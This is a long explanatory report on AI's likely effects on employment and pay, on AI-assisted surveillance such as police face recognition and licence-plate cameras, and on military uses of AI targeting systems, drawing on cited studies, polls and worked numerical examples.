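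Most of these forecasters have something to gain from their forecasts. Before its stock market debut, Anthropic told investors that knowledge work was worth more than $40 trillion a year worldwide. Scherer (2026), in *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn’t Nigh*, thinks the true figure is less than half that and sees no evidence that AI can capture much of it. A warning that AI will replace office workers also advertises what AI can do. But a reassuring forecast would help Anthropic by calming politicians, which Lichtenberg raises as a possible motive for Amodei's softer tone in May. Since Anthropic could gain from either kind of forecast, it is hard to infer from its interests whether its forecasts are too alarming or too reassuring. Goldman and McKinsey have clients who invest in AI or want help adopting it, and a forecast of large but manageable change suits that business.

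### When a machine takes over part of a job

AI usually takes over tasks rather than whole jobs. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans explains a framework that Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo published in 2019. Machines take over tasks that people used to do (the displacement effect), but innovation also creates new tasks that people do better than machines (the reinstatement effect). Cheaper production may also raise demand for workers by leading customers to buy more.

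Whether workers keep their jobs in Amodei's 90% example depends on how much more customers buy. Suppose AI does 90% of a lawyer's work at almost no cost, so that each lawyer can serve ten times as many clients, and competition brings fees down by 90%. The number of lawyers stays the same only if clients buy ten times as much legal work, which means they spend as much on lawyers in total as before. If they buy three times as much, seven in ten lawyers are no longer needed, and if they buy twenty times as much, the number of lawyers doubles. People might well want ten times as much legal advice, but they would hardly want ten times as many tax returns.

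When AI takes over some of a worker's tasks, the worker may do the remaining ones better. A lawyer who no longer has to read documents may prepare a better strategy, and the better service attracts clients. Gans calls this the focus mechanism. It works while people are still needed for some essential part of the job. Once a machine could credibly do that part too, the effect on wages becomes hard to predict.

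Pay and employment can move in opposite directions. Spellcheckers took over the part of proofreading that required the least expertise, and Thompson says that fewer proofreaders remained but they earned more. Taxi drivers became more numerous but earned less. It is therefore more useful for a worker to know which parts of her job AI can do than what share of it.

New tasks have been the main source of jobs in the long run. Briggs attributes about 85% of American job growth over the past 80 years to positions that technology created. He estimates that creating jobs 5% faster would absorb everyone AI displaces. The arithmetic is sound, since 5% of the 30 million jobs created each year is 1.5 million, or 15 million in ten years. But the new jobs will absorb displaced workers only if those workers can do them and live near them. Acemoglu also points out that no law of economics guarantees enough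 new jobs.

### If machines could do everything

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the extreme case, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do every task a person can. The paper divides work into tiny tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs for each. Machines can do every task below a threshold, which rises over time, and only people can do the rest. The tasks depend on one another, as cooking and serving do in a restaurant, so a shortage of one holds back total output.

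A simplified version of the model shows what happens to pay. Take one unit of labour and K units of capital, which here means machines, and let machines be able to do a share *a* of the tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, meaning that one task is a poor replacement for another, then output Y and the wage w are

Y = 1/(a²/K + (1 − a)²)  and  w = ((1 − a)Y)²

This holds until *a* reaches K/(K + 1). Beyond that point there are more people than the human-only tasks need, so some work on tasks that machines can also do, and everyone's pay drops to 1, the amount a machine earns. The numbers below are illustrative.

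| Tasks machines can do | Capital (K) | Output | Wage | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3 | 3.0 | 2.25 | 75% |
| 75% | 3 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 25% |
| 75% | 9 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 50% |
| All | 9 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |

With three units of capital, wages rise until machines can do about half of the tasks and then fall. When machines can do 75% of the tasks, the economy produces four times as much as it did without machines, but workers earn no more than they did then. Tripling the number of machines raises the wage to 4, because labor is again the scarce input. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. When machines can do every task, wages collapse, however many machines there are.

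Whether that happens depends on how many tasks are very hard to automate. If there are enough of them, wages can rise forever. In simulations where machines master every task within 5 or 20 years, the economy grows about ten times faster than usual while wages collapse. In another simulation, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but they recover once enough capital has accumulated, because some hard tasks remain. A society could also keep labour scarce by reserving certain jobs, such as judge or priest, for people.

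In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) agrees that labour's share of income would fall towards zero under AGI, but argues that total wages would not fall below their pre-AGI level, because workers could otherwise set up their own economy without AI and earn what they did before. Restrepo discloses that he sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council.

The two results are compatible because they have different starting points. Restrepo starts from an economy with no computing power, much like the first row of the table, where the wage is also 1. Korinek and Suh start from one in which people already work with plenty of capital. Restrepo's result therefore doesn't rule out a worker's pay falling from 4 to 1. His guarantee also covers only the total, so workers with particular skills could lose heavily, and it weakens if the separate economy has to compete with AI companies for land and energy.

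### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2025 essay that AI is a "normal technology". According to Lichtenberg's November article, Narayanan thinks AI will do for mental work what cranes did for physical work, and that people will spend more of their time checking and supervising while the core of the job shrinks.

Thompson explains why even a very capable AI might spread slowly. Besides being able to do a task, it needs the right information and has to be worth the cost. An AI that could advise patients well would still need their private medical records, and someone would have to build a system to supply them safely. He expects large companies to automate long before small ones. Dynan and colleagues add that public resistance could also slow the spread of AI and keep its economic effects small.

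The main reply is that AI has improved too quickly for anyone to rely on its present limits. Amodei points out that AI could hardly program at all four years earlier and now produces most of the software at the leading AI developers, with similar gains in law, finance and mathematics. This is a strong answer to arguments about what AI can't do, including part of McCrory's case. He notes that no occupation in the Labor Department's database has all of its tasks handled by Claude, but a better model could change that.

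It is a weaker answer to Thompson, because privacy rules and the cost of rebuilding a company's systems don't disappear when a model becomes more capable. These obstacles might shrink, though. Acemoglu thinks AI is spreading slowly because it lacks reliable, easy-to-use applications, and he says AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, could help developers build them.

So far the labour market looks more like Narayanan and Kapoor's account. AI improved enormously in 2026, yet in early November new claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week, the lowest four-week average on record. Berger notes that software developers' share of American employment rose over the past year, although AI is better at programming than at almost any other office work. This is good evidence that better AI does not lead to mass layoffs within months. It is much weaker evidence about the next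 recession, when Goldman expects most of the damage. Routine jobs have disappeared in past recessions and not returned in the recovery. If the same happens to office jobs, the "normal technology" view will offer little comfort, even if it is correct.

It looks unlikely, though not impossible, that AI will push unemployment to between 10% and 20% before 2030. Over several decades, the answer depends on how many tasks machines will remain unable to do, which nobody knows.

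### Getting poorer while the economy grows

Mass poverty would not require the economy to shrink. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay, and the rest goes to owners of capital. Suppose output is 100 and the labour share is 60%. If AI raises output by 20% while the labour share falls to 45%, workers' total pay falls from 60 to 54.

| | Before | After | Change |
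|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 120 | +20% |
| Workers' pay | 60 | 54 | −10% |
| Owners' income | 40 | 66 | +65% |

Total pay falls by 10% even though the country is richer. Restoring pay to its earlier level would take 6 units, which is 5% of the new output or 9% of what the owners now receive. Giving workers the same 20% gain as the economy would take 18 units, or 15% of the new output. With output up by 20%, total pay falls whenever the labour share drops below 50%.

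The 10% could mean a small pay cut for everyone, or it could mean that one worker in ten loses all their pay while the others lose nothing, which would cause far more poverty. Many workers also own some capital through pensions, which offsets part of their loss but doesn't help people without savings.

In this example, there would be enough money to prevent poverty, but governments might struggle to collect it because they usually tax pay more heavily than income from capital. If they taxed pay at 30% and income from capital at 15%, their revenue would fall from 24% of output to about 22%, just as more people needed help.

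Growth may also free up less government money than it seems to. In the mildest scenario from Dynan and colleagues, in which everyone gains, faster growth lowers American federal debt by 39% of GDP after 30 years. But about three-quarters of that improvement comes from assuming that benefits and public services grow more slowly than the rest of the economy. If they grew at the same rate, the government would have much less to spend on people who had lost their jobs.

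### Which remedies might work?

The main proposals differ in what they do for a person who loses a job to AI. Much of the evidence below comes from a framework by Anthropic (2026), which has an interest in the outcome, though the framework also cites unfavourable studies.

| Remedy | How it works | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payments | The government replaces lost income | Longer unemployment benefits in past slumps kept up spending and did little to discourage job search | People depend on the state for their income |
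| Wage insurance | The government covers part of the pay cut when a displaced worker takes a worse job | Encouraging in the United States, weaker in Canada and Germany | No help to people who find no job |
| Public jobs | The government pays for work in care, education and public services | These fields are short of staff, which does not prove that displaced office workers could fill the posts | Costly, and many posts need training |
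| Taxes on capital or AI | Governments take part of the owners' gains and spend it on other remedies | Little direct evidence for taxes on AI use | Capital can move abroad |
| Shared ownership | People hold accounts or public funds invested in AI companies | Accounts grow in value only slowly | Too late for people who lose work soon |

The disagreement over cash payments is partly about power. A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, and it would work even if no jobs were left. But Time's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* argues that work is most people's main source of bargaining power. Citizens whose labour nobody needs cannot strike, and a government that pays them has less reason to listen to them. Amodei expressed a similar worry in 2025, saying that democracy depends on ordinary people having leverage through the value they create.

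Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, would rather keep people in work. In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, he distinguishes jarring disruption for millions of workers from a world in which people hardly work at all. Irwin and Brown report his November proposal to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Sperling argues that workers can demand better pay and conditions when employers compete for staff. Congressman Greg Casar made a similar case in The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), calling for a mass employment programme funded by taxing AI. Full employment preserves workers' bargaining power in a way that cash can't, but it requires enough useful work that people do better than AI or that society prefers people to do.

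In 2025 Amodei suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models. Axios suggested that it could raise trillions of dollars. Raising even $1 trillion a year would require about $33 trillion in annual revenue. If the companies captured all of the $40 trillion that Anthropic attributes to knowledge work, the tax would raise $1.2 trillion. To replace lost pay on a large scale, a tax would have to be much higher or apply to capital in general.

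Shared ownership avoids some of this by giving people part of the profits directly. Noah Smith proposes on his economics blog, Noahpinion, that the American government take a stake in companies, along with policies to promote human work. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. Fortune (2026) reports that President Trump said in June that he would talk with AI executives about "giving back" to the public and that he expected the idea to be popular.

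Public opinion offers less guidance than he may think. The experiments described earlier suggest that most people want politicians to intervene, but this does not mean they want a basic income or a public job. Warnings about automation did little to increase support for any particular remedy.

Timing the aid is also difficult. Anthropic ties its proposals to the unemployment rate, with wage insurance at about 5%, longer unemployment benefits at about 10%, and possibly a basic income or a public investment fund if unemployment passes its historical peak. In the harshest scenario from Dynan and colleagues, unemployment would reach only about 6%, so few of these measures would start, even though 6% of workers had left the labor force. Anthropic does also advise governments to watch labor force participation and wages.

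Some remedies make sense whichever forecast proves right. The labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards, interviewed in Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, doubts that AI will create a permanently idle class but still wants the government to fix the safety net. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) likewise argues that the case for starting now does not depend on knowing which view of AI and work is correct. Unemployment insurance that pays quickly, for example, would help even in a recession that AI did not cause.

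### Countries that lose jobs but do not own the AI

Most of these remedies assume that a government can tax the people who gain. In the example above, owners' income rose by 26 units and workers' income fell by 6. If the AI companies are foreign and all 26 units go abroad, output inside the country still rises from 100 to 120, but residents' income falls from 100 to 94. Their government can then make up workers' losses only by taxing its own residents more or by taxing what the foreign companies sell there.

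A token tax could do the latter, since a country can tax sales to its own customers wherever the seller is based. It would work less well for a country that relies on income from answering calls or writing software for foreign clients. If those clients switch to AI in their own countries, the country that did the work loses that income and has no local sale to tax.

The outcome also depends on how much AI companies can charge. If many companies offer similar models, competition should push prices towards the cost of running them, and most of the gain will go to users, including clinics and small businesses in poor countries. If a few companies control the best models, more of the gain will go to their shareholders.

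Many governments would struggle to get help quickly to people who lose their jobs. Only 52% of the world's population has any form of social protection, according to International Labour Organization figures cited by Anthropic. For the other 48%, losing a job can lead to poverty almost at once, so unemployment that a rich country could absorb would do them far more harm.

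## Does AI make mass surveillance easier, and do people oppose it?

Governments and companies already use AI to watch people. Mass surveillance means monitoring whole populations without individual suspicion, and AI makes it much cheaper because software can do the looking, listening and cross-checking that people used to do. Public opinion depends heavily on who is watching and why. Most people in England and Wales support police use of face recognition, while more Americans oppose police licence-plate cameras than support them.

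### From a camera to a file on a person

Without software to analyze it, somebody has to watch a camera's footage. Face recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and measures how similar it is to the lists for known faces. If the similarity passes a threshold the operator chose, the system reports a match. Reading license plates is easier because the software only has to recognize the characters. Voice recognition compares features of a person's speech.

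The name or plate number then links the sighting to other records. One sighting of a car reveals little, but two months of sightings can show where the driver sleeps, works, worships and sees a doctor. Software can infer a religion or an illness from these places, sometimes wrongly. Deleting the names offers little protection. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) found that four records of where and when a person was were enough to single out 95% of the 1.5 million people in a set of phone records. Americans have worried about linked files since the databank controversy of the 1960s, but the files of that time held far less about people's movements.

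Language models can also sort messages by what the writer seems to mean, so they can pick out a message that supports a strike without using the word, which a keyword search would miss. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) cites an earlier warning that such models could make it cheaper to classify political dissent automatically, and that people who think they are being watched may censor themselves.

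Surveillance used to be limited by the number of people available to do it, even where the law set no limit. American police could follow a car on public roads without a warrant, but doing so for a month took a team of officers and several vehicles. In a 2012 case about a GPS tracker, Justice Samuel Alito of the US Supreme Court wrote that the greatest protections of privacy before computers were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 in a country of some 16 million people, yet could listen to only a small part of its conversations.

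AI makes mass surveillance easier by reducing the number of people needed to listen. If a million people each spend half an hour a day on the phone with one another, they produce 250,000 hours of conversation. Listening to all of it would take about 31,000 people working eight-hour days. Software can transcribe and sort the calls, so staff only have to deal with the ones it flags. Their workload depends on how often the software is wrong.

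### Ten wanted people in a crowd of a million

Suppose a million people walk past a camera and the police are looking for ten of them. The system finds 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It produces nine true matches and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is correct. Most alerts are false because there are about 100,000 innocent people for every wanted person.

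| Share of innocent people flagged | True matches | False matches | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.0003% | 9 | 3 | 75% |

The table keeps the number of true matches at nine for simplicity. In practice, a stricter threshold reduces false matches but also misses more wanted people.

The last row uses a real error rate from London's Metropolitan Police (the Met), which reported false alerts for 0.0003% of more than three million faces, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) credits the cameras with 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025. That is about 320 arrests per million faces, so wanted people were far more common in these crowds than in the example. The Met can count false alerts because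 officers check the people they stop, but it can't count the wanted people the cameras missed.

A trial by Britain's railway police went much worse than the Met's deployments, despite a similar false-alert rate. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that the force spent £320,000 scanning over 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests. At the Met's arrest rate, it would have made about 160 arrests, but even accurate software leads to few if hardly anyone on the watchlist walks past.

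Eight of the Met's ten false alerts were for Black people. The force says the sample was very small and that the imbalance is not statistically significant. But even if 40% of the people scanned had been Black, eight or more of the ten false alerts would be for Black people by chance only about once in 80 times. The force may have made a different comparison, and a watchlist with many Black faces would produce more false matches among Black passers-by. Ten cases are too few to establish the cause, but enough to justify investigating it.

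The psychologists Kay Ritchie and Katie Gray, writing for the University of Reading, argue that older findings about racial bias no longer describe the best facial recognition systems. A 2018 study found error rates 40 times higher for darker-skinned women than for white men. In recent American government tests, the leading algorithms still had slightly more false positives for non-white faces, but below 0.5%. People do much worse at similar tasks, with error rates of up to 34% on standard face-matching tests. That is a good argument for using software instead of an officer with a photograph, but software can also compare three million faces in a year, which an officer can't.

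Larger databases also produce more false matches. Suppose one comparison in a billion produces a false match. A watchlist of 10,000 faces would then produce an average of one false match per 100,000 people scanned, while a database of 1.2 billion images would produce an average of 1.2 false matches per scan. A large database therefore needs a much stricter matching threshold, or someone who can tell the candidates apart.

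### Immigration agents and cameras on American roads

American immigration agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which draws on Department of Homeland Security collections with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to federal records in Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). Bloomberg reports that agents have pulled images while detaining suspected undocumented immigrants and American protesters. According to EPIC (2025), a privacy group, the department's privacy analysis indicates that people cannot opt out and that the government keeps their data for 15 years, even if they are citizens.

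Other claims about the app remain allegations. Illinois and Chicago allege in a lawsuit that agents have used it over 100,000 times, according to The Biggish, a technology site. A lawsuit in Maine accuses the department of using it and other tools to intimidate people who film arrests, according to Biometric Update, a trade publication. CADE's *Coalition warns DHS that ICE’s Mobile Fortify facial recognition app poses serious* describes a reported "Super Query" that links a scanned face to vehicles, addresses and travel records. If that report is right, one scan in the street completes most of the steps needed to turn a camera image into a file on someone.

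Licence-plate cameras affect far more people. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Flock Safety, the best-known supplier, has contracts with more than 5,000 American law enforcement agencies. The cameras photograph the backs of passing cars, and police can search the records later. Residents have campaigned against the cameras partly because they fear that local data will help federal agents deport people.

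Towns give various reasons for dropping Flock. Mountain View, California, ended its contract in February 2026 after learning of unauthorised access, while Dunwoody, Georgia, kept its cameras (Lee, 2026, *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras*). Tempe, Arizona, dropped Flock even though its officials said the cameras had helped police (Stieber, 2026, *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras*). In Avon, Colorado, the council voted 4–3 to cancel after residents raised concerns about data security and AI, according to a list kept by the Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm.

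TechSpot (2026) reports 165 cancellations in almost eight months of 2026, about 3% of the communities Flock says it serves. Flock replied that new city partnerships had outnumbered nonrenewals by about ten to one. If nonrenewals included all 165 cancellations, Flock would have gained about 1,650 cities in that time, which seems high for a company with about 5,000 communities, so it may be leaving out contracts that cities ended early. Cities that leave Flock may also keep using plate readers. Denver bought them from another company, Axon, according to the security site Breached.company (2026).

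Some of the anger is about what happens to the data the cameras collect. A sheriff in Wisconsin said his department had understood that Flock would keep data for 30 days and use it only for public safety. The Highland County Press' *Poll* reports that several agencies in the state left Flock after learning that the company kept data for five years and sold it as a traffic product. Police have also abused the system. Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers* (2026) quotes Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, as saying that the company did not create police abuse but built the tools to find it. Search logs do make abuse easier to prove, but the system also lets one officer track a former partner across many towns from his desk.

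### Watching employees

Employers can collect much of the same data with less public debate, since workers often have to accept monitoring to keep their jobs. In a 2025 OECD study, about 90% of American managers said their firm used at least one kind of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with about 40% of managers in Japan. These figures count simple scheduling tools as well as software that records keystrokes.

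There is little evidence that watching people more closely makes them work better. Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples of workers in a 2022 meta-analysis and found that those monitored electronically performed no better and were slightly more stressed. This is an average, so monitoring could still help in some cases, such as when cameras warn tired drivers.

### Support depends on the purpose

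The most detailed poll on police face recognition is the Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025). It surveyed a probability sample of 3,920 people in England and Wales in January 2025. Asked whether they "support or oppose the use of facial recognition technology in policing", 64% supported it and 11% opposed it. The survey then described four uses and asked how acceptable each was, with these results in per cent:

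| Police use | Always acceptable | At least sometimes acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a suspect from an image after a crime | 36 | 97 |
| Scanning passers-by for vulnerable people | 31 | 91 |
| Scanning passers-by for suspects | 24 | 88 |
| Photographing someone an officer has stopped | 17 | 84 |

The nearly unanimous support in the second column includes people who answered only "sometimes", many of whom would accept cameras in some places and not in others. While 81% accepted live scanning at airports and 64% at protests, only 37% accepted it in residential streets. Opposition was conditional too, as 54% of the 306 people who called live scanning for suspects never acceptable then accepted it when the crime was murder.

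Trust in the police matters about as much as the purpose. Support was 81% among people who trusted the police completely and 30% among those who did not trust them at all. In Ritchie and Gray's January 2026 survey of 1,001 people, almost 80% were comfortable with police searching for people on watchlists, about the same as in 2020, but the share who trusted police to use the technology responsibly fell from 63% to about 55%.

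Surveys elsewhere in Britain had similar results. Biometric Update reports that 72% of Scots supported police use of technology to recognise wanted people in public spaces, up six points from 2021. In Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets*, 53% would accept less privacy in public if it helped police catch more criminals, while 24% put privacy first.

Americans gave a different answer to a differently worded question. In *What the Flock* (2026), by the progressive polling group Navigator Research, 55% of registered voters agreed that fighting crime should not require constant surveillance of everyone and collecting data on millions of innocent people. Because the British question mentions catching criminals and the American one mentions watching innocent people, the two polls can't show how far the countries differ. Navigator also found that voters opposed police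 use of Flock cameras by 23 points, with 17% unsure, which implies about 53% opposed and 30% in favor.

Slashdot reports a YouGov survey of 20,000 Americans in which 46% opposed Flock's licence-plate cameras in their communities and 38% supported them. A majority had been in favour a year earlier. But when the Center Square, a news service, offered voters a middle option in October, 39% wanted plate readers only for serious crimes or emergencies, 29% thought them worth using because they help solve crimes, and 25% said they created too much risk to privacy. Police1's *Survey* (2026) found that 54% opposed plate readers overall, but nearly 60% would keep existing programmes. Many Americans seem to want plate readers limited more than removed. In New Jersey, 66% wanted police to delete plate data after six months (News 12 New Jersey's *Drivers in Wayne in on Rutgers-Eagleton Poll*, 2026).

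Attitudes to monitoring migrants depend on how far the monitoring extends. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 56% of Americans favoured requiring people who want to enter the country to let officers review their social media accounts. But PRRI's *Immigration Enforcement, ICE, and Civil Liberties in the Second Trump Administration* found that only 24% favoured regular surveillance and arrests by immigration officers at places such as schools, hospitals and churches. That question combines surveillance with arrests, so some people may have objected only to the arrests. The first policy also applies to foreigners abroad, while the second could affect anyone taking a child to school.

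Americans are less accepting of AI surveillance by employers. In Pew's December 2022 survey, 61% opposed using AI to track workers' movements on the job, and 51% opposed using it to record what people do on their work computers.

Few surveys compare countries directly. *Between security and convenience* (Kostka et al., 2021) reports a 2019 survey of internet users in which 67% in China accepted face recognition, compared with 50% in Britain, 48% in the United States and 38% in Germany. Some Chinese respondents may have said they accepted it because they did not want to criticise their government.

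### Does it reduce crime?

The arrests are the clearest argument for these tools. Over a quarter of the Met's 962 arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls, including suspected rapists. Of more than 1,400 people arrested with the system's help by October 2025, over 1,000 had been charged or cautioned. The system deleted the images of people who did not match, so nearly everyone lost their anonymity only briefly. A victim whose attacker has avoided the police for years could reasonably consider that a small sacrifice.

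But arrest counts don't show how many suspects the police would have caught anyway, or what else the officers could have done with their time. To learn whether a system reduces crime, researchers need to compare places that have it with similar places that don't.

The best-known British result lacks such a comparison. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, and that crime there fell 10.5% from a year earlier. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* notes that the Met chose Croydon partly for its high crime rates. When crime in an area is unusually high, it often falls back towards normal without any new policy. Offenders may also have moved to nearby streets, and crime might have fallen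 across London for other reasons.

Research on older surveillance technology finds modest effects on crime. In *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (2019), Piza and colleagues reviewed 40 years of studies and found that crime fell about 13% in areas with cameras relative to comparison areas. The effect was clearest in car parks, and violent crime showed no significant change. In an early experiment, Lum and colleagues (2011) sent patrols with plate readers to randomly chosen crime hot spots and found no clear reduction in crime. Those patrols had only a few readers, so a dense network of fixed cameras could work better.

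Johnson and colleagues offer stronger support for face recognition in *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2024). They compared 268 cities and found that homicide and other serious violence fell after police adopted the technology. But cities did not adopt it at random, and those that chose it may have improved their detective work in other ways at the same time. These tools plausibly help solve crimes, but nobody has yet shown how much crime live face recognition prevents.

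### Does surveillance deter protest and reading?

The best evidence on how AI surveillance affects protest comes from China, where police use face recognition for real-time surveillance on a scale that Ritchie and Gray contrast with Britain's. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman matched records of local unrest to police purchases of face recognition. They found that police bought more of it after unrest, and that there was then less unrest than there would otherwise have been.

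The economists used the weather to test the second finding, because police buy face recognition where they expect trouble and a simple comparison would be misleading. Fine weather usually makes protests more likely, but it had a weaker effect in places that had bought more face recognition. Since the weather does not depend on what the police buy, this is fairly good evidence that the technology, or something that came with it, suppressed protest. Police might have added officers or ordinary cameras at the same time. The data also come from news reports, which could miss protests in places with tighter censorship.

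Surveillance can also deter lawful reading. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance. Visits fell immediately and kept declining, though scholars and worried citizens have good reason to read such articles. Interest in the subject may have been fading for other reasons, but that would not easily explain the sudden drop that month.

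There is less evidence about face recognition in democracies. In the Home Office survey, 4% said they would completely avoid an area if they knew police were using live face recognition there, and 17% would consider avoiding it or spending less time there, while 8% would be more willing to enter. Members of ethnic minorities were more likely to say they would stay away or consider it. These are answers to a hypothetical question, and most people would probably still walk down their own high street, though they could more easily skip a protest.

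### Legal limits

The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit rules. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using real-time face recognition and similar biometric identification in public spaces, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people or particular victims of crimes such as abduction, to act against a specific and imminent threat to life or a real threat of terrorism, and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must approve it, normally in advance.

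The Act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras, and it bans software that infers emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. But it regulates identification from recorded footage as a high-risk use rather than banning it, so a person who attended a protest can still be identified from footage afterwards. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, calls the Act's safeguards vague and easy to circumvent, while the British campaign group Liberty wants a law inspired by the Act.

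Britain has relied on what the POST briefing for Parliament calls a "patchwork" of laws. The Metropolitan Police defeated a court challenge to its live face recognition in 2026. In November the government proposed a specific law, a watchdog that could seek injunctions against forces that break the rules, and a requirement to use the technology only when officers believe wanted people could be present. This requirement would address the base-rate problem, since it is meant to keep cameras away from crowds with no wanted people in them. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) says the changes would be made through the Police Reform Bill. Meanwhile, the government is increasing the number of camera vans from ten to 50.

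The US Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's past phone location records. The ruling did not decide whether months of license plate sightings deserve the same protection. Flock's Langley has asked states to make illegal use of the company's data a crime, which would punish officers who abuse the system but would not limit how much data Flock collects. AI companies can also set limits, as Anthropic tried to do in its dispute with the Pentagon over mass domestic surveillance, but a company can change its terms without asking the people being watched.

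## What do people think of AI in war, and how is it used?

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about surveillance and also about the company's refusal to let the American armed forces use its chatbot, Claude, in weapons that choose their own targets. Most polls about military AI cover such weapons, although they are a small part of how armed forces use AI.

### Who makes the final decision?

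An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some have existed for decades. After launch, the Israeli Harpy searches for enemy radar signals and dives onto the source of one that matches its settings. By then the people who launched it can no longer call it off, according to *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an article in the journal Security Studies. A pilot still chooses the targets of an ordinary armed drone, though the drone may fly and land by itself.

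Targeting decision support is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve. Armed forces also use AI for intelligence and logistics, for example to find supply routes in satellite images or to predict which trucks will break down. Headlines about "killer robots" can refer to any of these uses. Knowing whether a person made the last decision before the weapon fired helps readers tell which one a story describes.

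### Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Israeli commanders have spoken openly about using AI to propose targets. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli armed forces until January 2023, told the news site Ynet that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said a new system produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021.

The most serious allegations come from Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for the magazine +972. Six Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023. They said Lavender was wrong about roughly 10% of the people it marked, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds approving a target, mostly to check that the target was male. They also said commanders accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

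The Israeli army denies using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says that analysts must examine each target independently. In both the army's and the officers' accounts, software combines intelligence about individuals and a person approves the strike, so Lavender is decision support and not an autonomous weapon. The accounts differ on whether that person really checked anything. Outsiders can't settle the question because the officers are anonymous and the army's records are secret.

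Autonomous drones and ground robots now provide a tactical advantage in Ukraine, according to Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*. But a pilot often still chooses the target of a drone described as autonomous. Jamming tends to cut the radio link just before the drone arrives, so engineers add software that keeps it flying towards that target. Bondar (2025), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported that such guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Claims that drones in Ukraine also choose which people to kill without human input are hard to check, because a drone's wreckage doesn't show whether a person or software chose its target.

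The 2026 war with Iran is the least clear of the three. Jungherr and colleagues cite reports that AI-enabled target selection let the United States hit an unprecedented number of targets in a short time, and other reports of civilian casualties. The Pentagon's use of such tools is well documented. According to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the Pentagon began using Claude for various military operations in 2024. It is much harder to establish whether AI caused particular deaths in Iran, because a bomb can also hit the wrong building when the intelligence is old or a commander accepts the risk.

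### When there are more targets than time

Suppose software proposes 100 targets a day, and an analyst needs four hours to check one properly, including who lives there and how old the intelligence is. Checking them all takes 400 hours, or one eight-hour day for 50 analysts. Five analysts would have only 24 minutes for each target.

The figures alleged for Lavender are far more extreme. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, while spending an hour on each would take more than 18 working years. If 10% of the names were wrong, the list wrongly included 3,700 people, and checking that a target was a man would have caught few of them.

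The American armed forces have also set ambitious goals for speed. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) studied an army corps that used a system called Maven to do with about 20 people what had taken more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. The corps aimed to accept or reject 1,000 targets an hour. If 20 people divided the decisions evenly and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

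People also check less carefully when a machine is usually right. Jungherr and colleagues cite research showing that people who monitor automated systems can lose track of what is happening and find it harder to step in. They argue that a human "in the loop" has real control only if they can understand what the system is doing, intervene in time and answer for the result.

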